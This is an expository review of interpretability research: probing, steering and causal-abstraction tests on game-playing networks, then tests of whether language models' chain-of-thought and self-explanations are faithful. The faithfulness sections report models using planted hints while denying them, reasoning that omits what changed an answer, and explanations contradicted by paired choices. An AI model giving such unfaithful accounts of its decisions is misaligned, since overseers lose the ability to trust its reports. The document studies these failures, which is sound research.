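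Steering adds a vector, often the weights of a probe for some concept, to the network's activity, so the analyst doesn't need a second run. Choosing the vector's size is difficult. A small vector may have no effect, and a large one can push the network into a state it never normally reaches, where it acts erratically.

Ablation removes the contribution of one part of the network, for example by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many inputs. It shows whether the policy needs that part, but gives little evidence of what the part represents, since a damaged policy can fail for many reasons.

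### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a complete proposed algorithm instead of a single part. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory, warns against "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internal workings. The analyst writes the explanation as a small causal model and matches each of its variables to a part of the network, then makes the same swap in both and compares the outputs.

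Suppose the proposed algorithm for a cart has two variables. L is true if the lamp is on the left, and O is true if the left-hand road is open. The cart turns left only if both are true. In the base run, the lamp is on the right and the left-hand road is open, so the cart turns right. In the source run, the lamp is on the left but the left-hand road is blocked, so the cart turns right again. Copying only L from the source run into the base run makes both variables true, so the algorithm outputs a left turn, which neither run produced. The analyst then does the same in the network, copying the activity of the units matched to L from the source run into the base run. If the cart turns left, the network and the algorithm agree on this pair of runs.

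The score is called interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Over N pairs of a base input b and a source input s, it is

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[ F(b; U ← U(s)) = A(b; L ← L(s)) ]

F is the network, A is the algorithm, U is the group of units matched to L, and the arrow means "replace with the value from the source run". The bracketed term is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If they agree for 170 of 200 pairs, the IIA is 0.85.

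That number needs a baseline. If the algorithm predicts that swapping L will leave the turn unchanged in 100 of the 200 pairs, units with no influence on the turn would still score 0.5, provided that the cart normally follows the algorithm.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say that an IIA of 100% shows that the algorithm is a faithful explanation under the interventions performed. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate the score from a random sample of inputs.

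A variable may also be spread over many units. To find it, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the network's activity that lines the variable up with a few of the rotated axes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes training this rotation to maximise IIA. A high IIA may therefore reflect the search as well as the network.

### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

The most thorough work of this kind on a game-playing policy concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A type of network called a DRC plays the game well without any built-in model for simulating moves. Its memory is a grid that matches the board, and its three layers each run three times before every move. It solves more levels if it first has to stand still for a few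 steps. This improvement suggests planning, though fixed rules of thumb that take time to compute might also produce it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) first hypothesized that a plan would contain two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never". The researchers trained linear probes to predict both concepts from the 32 numbers that a layer's memory holds for that square. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed something about the agent's future moves.

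The predicted directions formed routes from boxes to targets when plotted over the whole board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate as the network kept computing.

To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In 25 levels the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in another 25 it had to push a box to a target. They rotated and reflected these to make 200 of each type. Normally the agent took the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector at squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

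| Layer changed | Longer walk, trained probe | Longer walk, random probe | Longer push, trained probe | Longer push, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely. Almost any disturbance along the short route may divert the agent from it. If so, some of the trained probes' success comes from where the researchers intervened and not from what the vectors represent. The result for pushes in layer 3 is hardest to explain this way, because random vectors almost never worked there.

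Levels built around two routes are also a gentle test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and ran their main test on 24,000 data points from a standard set of hard levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change to the activity h that would raise a probe's reading, h·p, to a chosen value α:

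h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

For example, if h is (1, 1) and p is (3, 4), the reading is 7. To raise it to 30, the formula adds 23/25 of p to h, so h becomes (3.76, 4.68). If the reading is already above 30, h stays the same. For probes that predict a direction, the researchers also set the readings for the other directions to zero.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Interventions that changed the action as intended | Best case |
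|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box's next move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

F1 measures accuracy, penalising both false alarms and misses. The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but intervening with either rarely has the intended effect. From the prediction scores alone, an analyst would have concluded that the policy uses three or four concepts, though the evidence of use is strong for only one.

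The average for boxes is low partly because the network was hard to steer into pushes that would obviously trap a box. The best-case column allows for this by counting a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, which makes it a more generous measure.

When the researchers stopped intervening to favour a worse plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. They suggest that their edits, which changed only one square, left contradictory information about the other squares in place.

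### The circuit that builds the plan

The same network has a simpler representation than the probes suggested. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected every channel by hand and labelled 59 of them path channels. For example, a high value at one square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

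The researchers first tested these labels by ablation. At each step they erased a channel's stored value and let the network recompute it from the current board, which removed the channel's long-term memory but left its immediate response. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Because the two groups differ in size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, and performance still fell by 41.3%.

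The researchers then edited channels to make the agent take a different action, using 10,000 recorded moves. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, slightly more than the earlier box probe's best result of 82.5%. Editing the agent channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the agent probe. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The agent probe's low success rate was therefore partly due to the probe itself, and a weak intervention does not prove that a policy ignores a concept.

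This also helps reconcile the two sets of probe results. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route in levels where it was walking towards the boxes, which is when those channels should matter most.

The weights that connect the channels show how a plan forms. Connections from the image first mark a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. Other connections, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen these marks square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. They favour straight lines over turns. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, letting another grow. If two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one route prevails.

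Several interventions tested this account. In a level with two equally good routes, deleting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. To test the erasing mechanism, the researchers collected moments from 512 levels when part of a plan had faded next to a negative value, and made that value positive. The plan survived in 85.1% of cases in channels that store distant moves and 48.9% in channels that store imminent ones. The lower figure is expected because negative values in those channels also play a role in the competition between routes.

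The circuit suggests that the agent chooses whichever route connects first. This is usually the shorter route, so an observer would say that the agent prefers short routes. The most telling test was expected to contradict that description. The researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares from completion. The agent chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

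The account also led to a repair. The network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares because its plans faded with distance. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve levels up to 25 by 25.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, and found the competition between directions in most of them. But 21 channels in the main network still have no clear meaning. They also can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes its plan. They studied only this type of network and only Sokoban.

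It is less clear whether the network searches than whether it plans. Bush and colleagues compare its behaviour to a search that works from both ends at once, based mainly on inspecting how the decoded routes develop. The 2024 paper defines search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. It reports finding no representation of a plan's value and concludes, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. The later paper describes competing routes and something like a value for each, although that value doesn't account for extra steps. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how explicit an evaluation must be to count as search.

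### Mazes, CoinRun and chess

The Sokoban route tests are persuasive because the researchers predicted where the agent would go, not just that its behaviour would change. In other studies of game-playing networks, researchers varied in how much they predicted before intervening.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels appeared to mark the cheese's position. If they do, replacing their activity with activity from another maze should rarely matter when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, but should redirect the agent when it is not. Across 200 mazes,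 the replacement changed the agent's most likely action at a key junction in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and 40% when it was elsewhere. The prediction held, but the 11% suggests that these channels also carry something other than the cheese's position.

The researchers could also redirect the agent toward a chosen square by setting just one of 32,768 activity values to a large positive number. Averaged over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes, the agent's probability per step of heading straight for the chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Because the researchers had tuned the size of their edits, the direction of the effect is better evidence than its strength.

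In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues edited a CoinRun network so that it ignored a chosen object. The edit should make the agent fail more often at that object, but about as often as before at other hazards. Checking the other hazards matters because an edit that made the agent worse overall would also cause more failures at the chosen object.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network that proposes moves for the program Leela Chess Zero, without the program's usual search. The network keeps separate activity for each square, and it scores a move from the activity at the squares where the move starts and ends. So the researchers guessed that it would also represent future moves at their start and end squares. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't.

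For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board that changed the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then patched activity from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land (the player's next move after the opponent's reply) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55.

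The researchers also noticed that one component often passed information from the third move's square to the first move's square. To test whether this mattered, they set that single connection to zero, which reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the component's 4,095 other connections together had a much smaller effect.

The original guess was partly wrong, because the second move's square was not similarly important. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that losing information about the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Either could be true, but they proposed both explanations after seeing the result.

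A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found effects from moves as far ahead as the fifth and seventh. The size of these effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle, and the component that stood out in the first study was important for one set of three-move puzzles but less important for the others. The claim that the network looks ahead therefore applies only to certain positions.

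Even a real mechanism may not determine the action. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reads out the move that the same network would output if its computation stopped after each layer. The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at a middle layer would give the correct move but the final output is a different one, and repeated Jenner's tests on them. The look-ahead was still there and still affected the output, though somewhat less, so a prediction based on it alone would have been wrong in every one of these puzzles. The late layers increasingly favoured safe moves over sacrifices and attacks, and steering the network against this preference recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

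### Interventions that open an unused pathway

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is the sum of these values after multiplying them by 0, 2 and 1 respectively. Only the third unit passes x to the output. The first unit also holds x, but its value is multiplied by 0. The second unit is always 0 in normal use, although changing it would change the output.

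To patch along a direction v, a unit vector that may combine several units, the analyst replaces only the part of the activity that lies along v:

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

The table shows what happens when activity from an input of 5 goes into a run whose input is 1.

| What the analyst patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 | +4 |
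| Sum of the first two units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Difference of the first two units | 3, −2, 1 | −3 | −4 |
| All three units | 5, 0, 5 | 5 | +4 |

Patching the sum of the first two units works as well as patching the third because the patch combines the first unit's variation with the second unit's influence. This creates a pathway that carries no signal in ordinary runs.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They gave it unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to someone, where the model should fill in "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the order of the names to do this. The researchers used DAS to find a direction in one layer that seemed to represent this order. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole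 layer strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't influence later layers, patching the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

The method also succeeded with a direction in the model's main stream of activity, which carries information between layers. Intervening on this direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model now preferred the wrong name on average. After the same removal, the reduction was still 127.5%.

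In their reply, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They think such effects reflect how networks spread information over many units, and they argue that the removal test also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the number, yet applying the test to that unit lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

This counterexample depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the shortened direction to unit length, although they note that the original code does. With rescaling, the output is 5 again, but it is also 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because this network has only one output and both shortened directions point the same way. So the test can't identify the good direction in the toy network with or without rescaling. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test but doesn't show that the GPT-2 result is wrong.

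They also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The suspicious direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as finding nothing, since their own studies often reach an IIA of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so a part that consistently shifts the preference by half is important even if it can't reverse the answer alone.

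Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how a part can seem to have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that if an analyst splits activity into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, approximately, to the effect of patching everything. In the copying network, the sum is exact: 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. A part's effect exceeds the whole's only when the remaining parts have an opposing effect, and a search that rewards larger effects will tend to select such parts. On film reviews, a direction that DAS found in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of replacing the entire final state. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the whole state's effect, instead of rewarding larger effects, removed most of the excess.

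Makelov's successful direction looks less convincing by this standard, because its effect of 140.7% exceeds the 123.6% from patching the whole main stream at that point. Another direction, which the researchers calculated from the network's gradients without rewarding large patching effects, reached 111.5%. The stream clearly carries the order of the names, but the learned direction's extra effect may come from its training. Patching the whole part first is an easy precaution, and it would have immediately given reason for doubt in the suspicious GPT-2 layer.

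### Backup pathways that hide a cause

Interventions can also miss a real cause. In the cart with two redundant groups of units, switching off either group alone changes nothing. An analyst who tests one group at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters, because the effect appears only when both are switched off.

A backup may be harder to find if it starts working only after another part is damaged, because observing the undisturbed network would not reveal it. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on language models, in which later components compensated when an earlier one was removed. The analyst can look for such a backup by recording which later parts change after an ablation, then holding those parts at their original values and repeating the ablation. If the behaviour now fails, the ablated part was contributing to it.

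Changing the environment can also reveal a missed pathway, as moving the cheese did in the maze study. Without that comparison, the internal edit's success could have suggested that the explanation was complete.

### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

A more basic weakness of causal abstraction is that the analyst chooses how the network's activity corresponds to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this correspondence can be arbitrarily complex, then under what they call reasonable assumptions any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. A perfect match would then provide no information about the network.

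A cart with random weights shows roughly how this can happen. If its network's activity preserves all the details of the camera image, a sufficiently powerful map could compute from it which side the lamp is on and output the result as the network's "lamp variable". To carry out a swap, the map could translate the changed variable back into whatever activity makes the cart turn the required way. The explanation would then attribute to the network computations that the map performs.

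Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. The restriction assumes that networks represent concepts linearly, and without some such assumption there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues as saying that even a linear map can sometimes achieve an IIA above the network's own accuracy, perhaps because the map has partly learned the task.

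The Sokoban results are less exposed to this problem than most. Bush and colleagues trained their probes to predict moves, not to make interventions succeed, and the path channels need almost no map because each is a grid with one value per square of the board. The researchers still chose the labels after looking at the channels, and the 2024 study tuned the strength of its edits for the largest effect. But neither choice gave them much room to build the plan into the explanation, and a mislabelled channel would have sent the box in the wrong direction.

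## Testing what a language model says about its own decisions

Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model will explain any answer on request. It generates the explanation the same way it generates all its text, by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word based on the text so far.

Suppose a bank employee asks a model whether an applicant should get a loan, the model answers no, and the employee asks why. The model then continues a transcript that contains the application, its "no" and the new question. Any sensible reason for refusing a loan would be a good continuation, and a different model could supply one after reading the same transcript. The network can still draw on its internal activity from when it answered, so the explanation may contain information about the decision. But people who rate explanations during training reward the ones they find convincing, and they can't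 see what caused the answer.

A language model's chain of thought can omit a detail in the prompt that affected the answer, because the network still has access to the prompt when it chooses the answer. This can happen even though the reasoning comes before the answer, which makes it seem more reliable than an explanation given afterward. Researchers therefore test whether the reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer, and whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all.

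### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a cue to the prompt that would push a model towards a particular answer, then checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the cue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one version, in which the prompt contained example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. Models tended to choose the first option for the new question too. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which models trained to reason at length used a hint while denying that there was one.

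Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the test on three small models. They asked each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint favouring a different option, chosen at random. One such hint was a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the option is correct. When the model switched to the hinted option, they used another model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. For every model, dataset and kind of hint, the reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of the switched answers.

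Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these explanations are incomplete, not unfaithful. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and k = 16, this chance was close to 0.9 for one model but below 0.5 for the other two. When the hint was in the question's metadata or took the form of black squares beside an option, more samples made little difference.

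This is only a partial defence. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its responses, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. Someone who reads a single response will still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

Their other argument is stronger. They took explanations that had failed the test and replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for option B, and those arguments might then lead it to answer B. A reader would see arguments that affected the answer but not the opinion that prompted them.

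The test also covers only influences that a researcher thought to plant. If researchers examine only switched answers, a model that cites every hint as an influence, including hints that had no effect, gets a perfect score. As models become harder to sway, researchers have fewer switched answers to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

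### Altering the written reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's reasoning to test whether its answers depended on it. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. In one test, they cut the reasoning short after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there.

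In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The answer in this case depended on the written calculation.

The table shows four of the eight sets. The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the text.

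| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Two further tests checked whether the reasoning improved accuracy for reasons other than its content. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit didn't come merely from extra computing time. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the model was probably not storing information in its choice of words.

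If cutting the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the answer was probably already fixed. The reasoning may still accurately describe how the model reached it, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. Easy questions make this hard to judge. The model got 96% of the easy science questions right without any reasoning, so cutting the reasoning could hardly have changed many answers. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) takes its title from this kind of problem. It also questions Lanham's finding that larger models reason less faithfully on most tasks, because that result came from a single family of models.

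A newer benchmark goes further than adding one mistake. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, wrote a flawed argument for a different answer, placed it at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. They compared the resulting output o′ with the model's normal output o:

RF(o, o′) = 1 if χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Here χ is 1 if the output keeps the same position from its reasoning to its answer, or points out the flaw that made it change position. κ is 1 if the planted argument changed the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. A model can fail, for example, by continuing the flawed argument and then giving its original answer without identifying any error.

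Across 7,186 problems and 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed, mainly because they were inconsistent. Failures were most common in mathematics and code and less common in law and paper review. Comparisons within model families suggest that adding reinforcement learning after supervised training can make reasoning less faithful even when accuracy doesn't drop. Once the researchers controlled for model and task, accuracy was only weakly related to faithfulness.

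The failures behind the 49.7% figure occurred after researchers inserted text that the model did not write, so the figure does not mean that half of these models' ordinary explanations are false. A model that silently discards a planted error at least gets the problem right. If the formula is taken literally, a model also fails when it openly points out the error and returns to its original answer, because κ is then 0. The main results cover only open models, since companies often block edits to their commercial models' reasoning.

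### Comparing an explanation with a traced circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic compared a model's explanation directly with its internal computation. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and the two together gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

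Like the observers in the counsellor experiment, anyone who had been to school could have given that explanation without seeing the network. It describes a correct way to add, but not the one the researchers found.

This test compares the model's explanation with a traced circuit, and researchers have traced circuits for only a small part of what language models do. The tracing uses a simplified substitute for the network and leaves some of the computation unexplained, so it could miss a pathway that does carry the 1. A sum is also an unusual case because the model does it in one step, with no written working, whereas the grounds for a loan decision are mostly in the application, which the model can reread.

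### Measuring how much an explanation helps prediction

Mayne and colleagues propose measuring whether a model's explanation helps a second language model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. An explanation that reveals what the model bases its decisions on should help with this. The measure is a form of simulatability and requires neither a planted hint nor a circuit.

For example, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. The researchers then find another patient in the same dataset who differs in one or two features. A predictor model sees the first patient, the first answer and the second patient, and predicts what the original model will decide about the second. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

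NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations eliminated a net 30% of the predictor's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 is also nine points, but the gain is 0.90 because accuracy could rise by only ten points. A negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 points of accuracy. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more useful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

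Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict however good its explanations are. To estimate this effect, the researchers sampled two models repeatedly and calculated the maximum possible gain, which assumes a predictor that always knows the model's most likely answer. The maximum was 78% for Qwen3-32B, compared with an actual gain of 36%, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 35%. Inconsistency therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

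Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors were wrong. The rate was highest for the smallest models and between about 6% and 9% for the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do when driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

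The men died in both versions, so the two choices fit a preference for saving women better than they fit the stated principle. But the researchers recorded only one answer to each question, and a model with no settled preference could have produced this pair by chance. Repeating both questions many times would distinguish these explanations. Across the other datasets, misleading explanations mostly did not involve sensitive features. For example, when models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation raised the risk of a misleading explanation, but changes in sex and race did not.

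A high gain doesn't prove that an explanation is right about the cause. Mayne and colleagues take their comparison cases from real records for realism, but features that always vary together in the records will also vary together in the test. The cart's colour rule would therefore do well on junctions from its training log, even though it is wrong about the cause.

A low gain can be due to the predictor rather than the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. The researchers chose texts so that the classifier was right exactly half of the time, so a predictor that always gave the true category would score 0.5. With only the task description and the category names, predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding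 explanations changed few of their predictions.

Renaming the categories "Class 1" and "Class 2" stops predictors from classifying the texts directly, but Poché and colleagues found that it creates another shortcut. An "explanation" that gives only the predicted category's real name reveals what "Class 1" means, and it outscored all the genuine explanations of the same type.

NSG subtracts the predictor's accuracy without the explanation to account for what the predictor already knows, but it can't correct for a predictor that fails to use a good explanation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which also uses NSG, tells the predictor to predict the other model's behaviour rather than answer the question itself. This instruction may not be enough, since telling predictors to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores in Poché's experiments.

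### Whether models have privileged access to their own workings

Privileged access is knowledge of one's own states that outside observers don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that you can know you are hungry without watching yourself eat. If a language model had privileged access, its account of a decision could contain information that an equally well-informed outsider could not supply.

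Some apparent cases of privileged access fail this comparison. After writing a sentence, a model can sometimes name its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the setting, and another model that reads the same sentence guesses the temperature equally well.

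In a similar comparison, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, then measured the gain again.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
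| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were more useful than outside models' explanations in every model family, even when the outside models were stronger. They therefore pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson set for people, which is to do better than an outsider's guess. However, the outside models, which were given only the question and the answer, produced explanations that achieved about nine-tenths of the gain.

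The remaining tenth could have causes other than access to the decision. The outside model agreed with the original on one patient, but it may give less weight to age or chest pain and so disagree about the next. Its explanation will tend to reflect its own way of judging patients. A self-explanation comes from the same network that will judge the next patient, so it could be more useful even if the model had no access to how it judged this one. Models that reason before answering may also use that reasoning when they explain their answers. The Gemma 3 models don't reason before answering, and their advantage was the smallest, at 1.7 points.

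Binder and colleagues, whose study *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises, trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model was more accurate. Later work, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), objected that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also found that, even without special training, models predict themselves better than other models predict them, but the same objection applies.

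Experiments disagree on whether a model trained to predict its own decisions does better than another model trained to predict them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Qwen's predictions were exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama's 58.1%. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage for self-prediction when models predicted the effects of edits to more varied prompts.

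The difference between the tasks could explain this. In Li's experiment the answer is a single letter, so Qwen can predict its answer without the hint by, in effect, answering the question again while ignoring the hint. Llama can't do this because it has no copy of Qwen's network. Karvonen's models had to judge whether an edit would greatly change how often a behaviour appeared across many long responses, which a model can't work out from a single answer.

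The choice of outsider also matters. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen's 70.3, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1. Close relatives did as well as the model itself on this measure, which supports the objection about resemblance. With Qwen as the only outsider, Llama-3.1-8B would have looked as if it had privileged access to its own features.

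Outsiders may also need more training. With less than 1% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score from the judge, while Qwen reached only 35%. A gap between the two may therefore mean that the outsider learns more slowly, not that it can't access the information. For this reason, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) considers an imitator with limited training data a weak control, and instead compares models' self-descriptions with the actual behaviour of other models.

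Researchers disagree about what should count as privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a stricter standard from Song and colleagues, under which a model must be more reliable than any outside method that uses the same amount of computation or less. In the tasks the paper examines, a simple probe that uses only the network's initial representation of the input does as well as the model. A model could therefore outperform another language model, as in Binder's and Li's experiments, and still fail this standard.

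Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, avoid some of these problems by not using an outside model for comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of how hints had affected its answers before training, while keeping its behaviour close to the original. Its behaviour still drifted a little, so some of the training explanations went out of date. In two tasks about hints and framing and one about refusing requests, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of the cases where the old and new behaviour differed. If the model had only memorised the training explanations, its own explanations should have matched the old behaviour.

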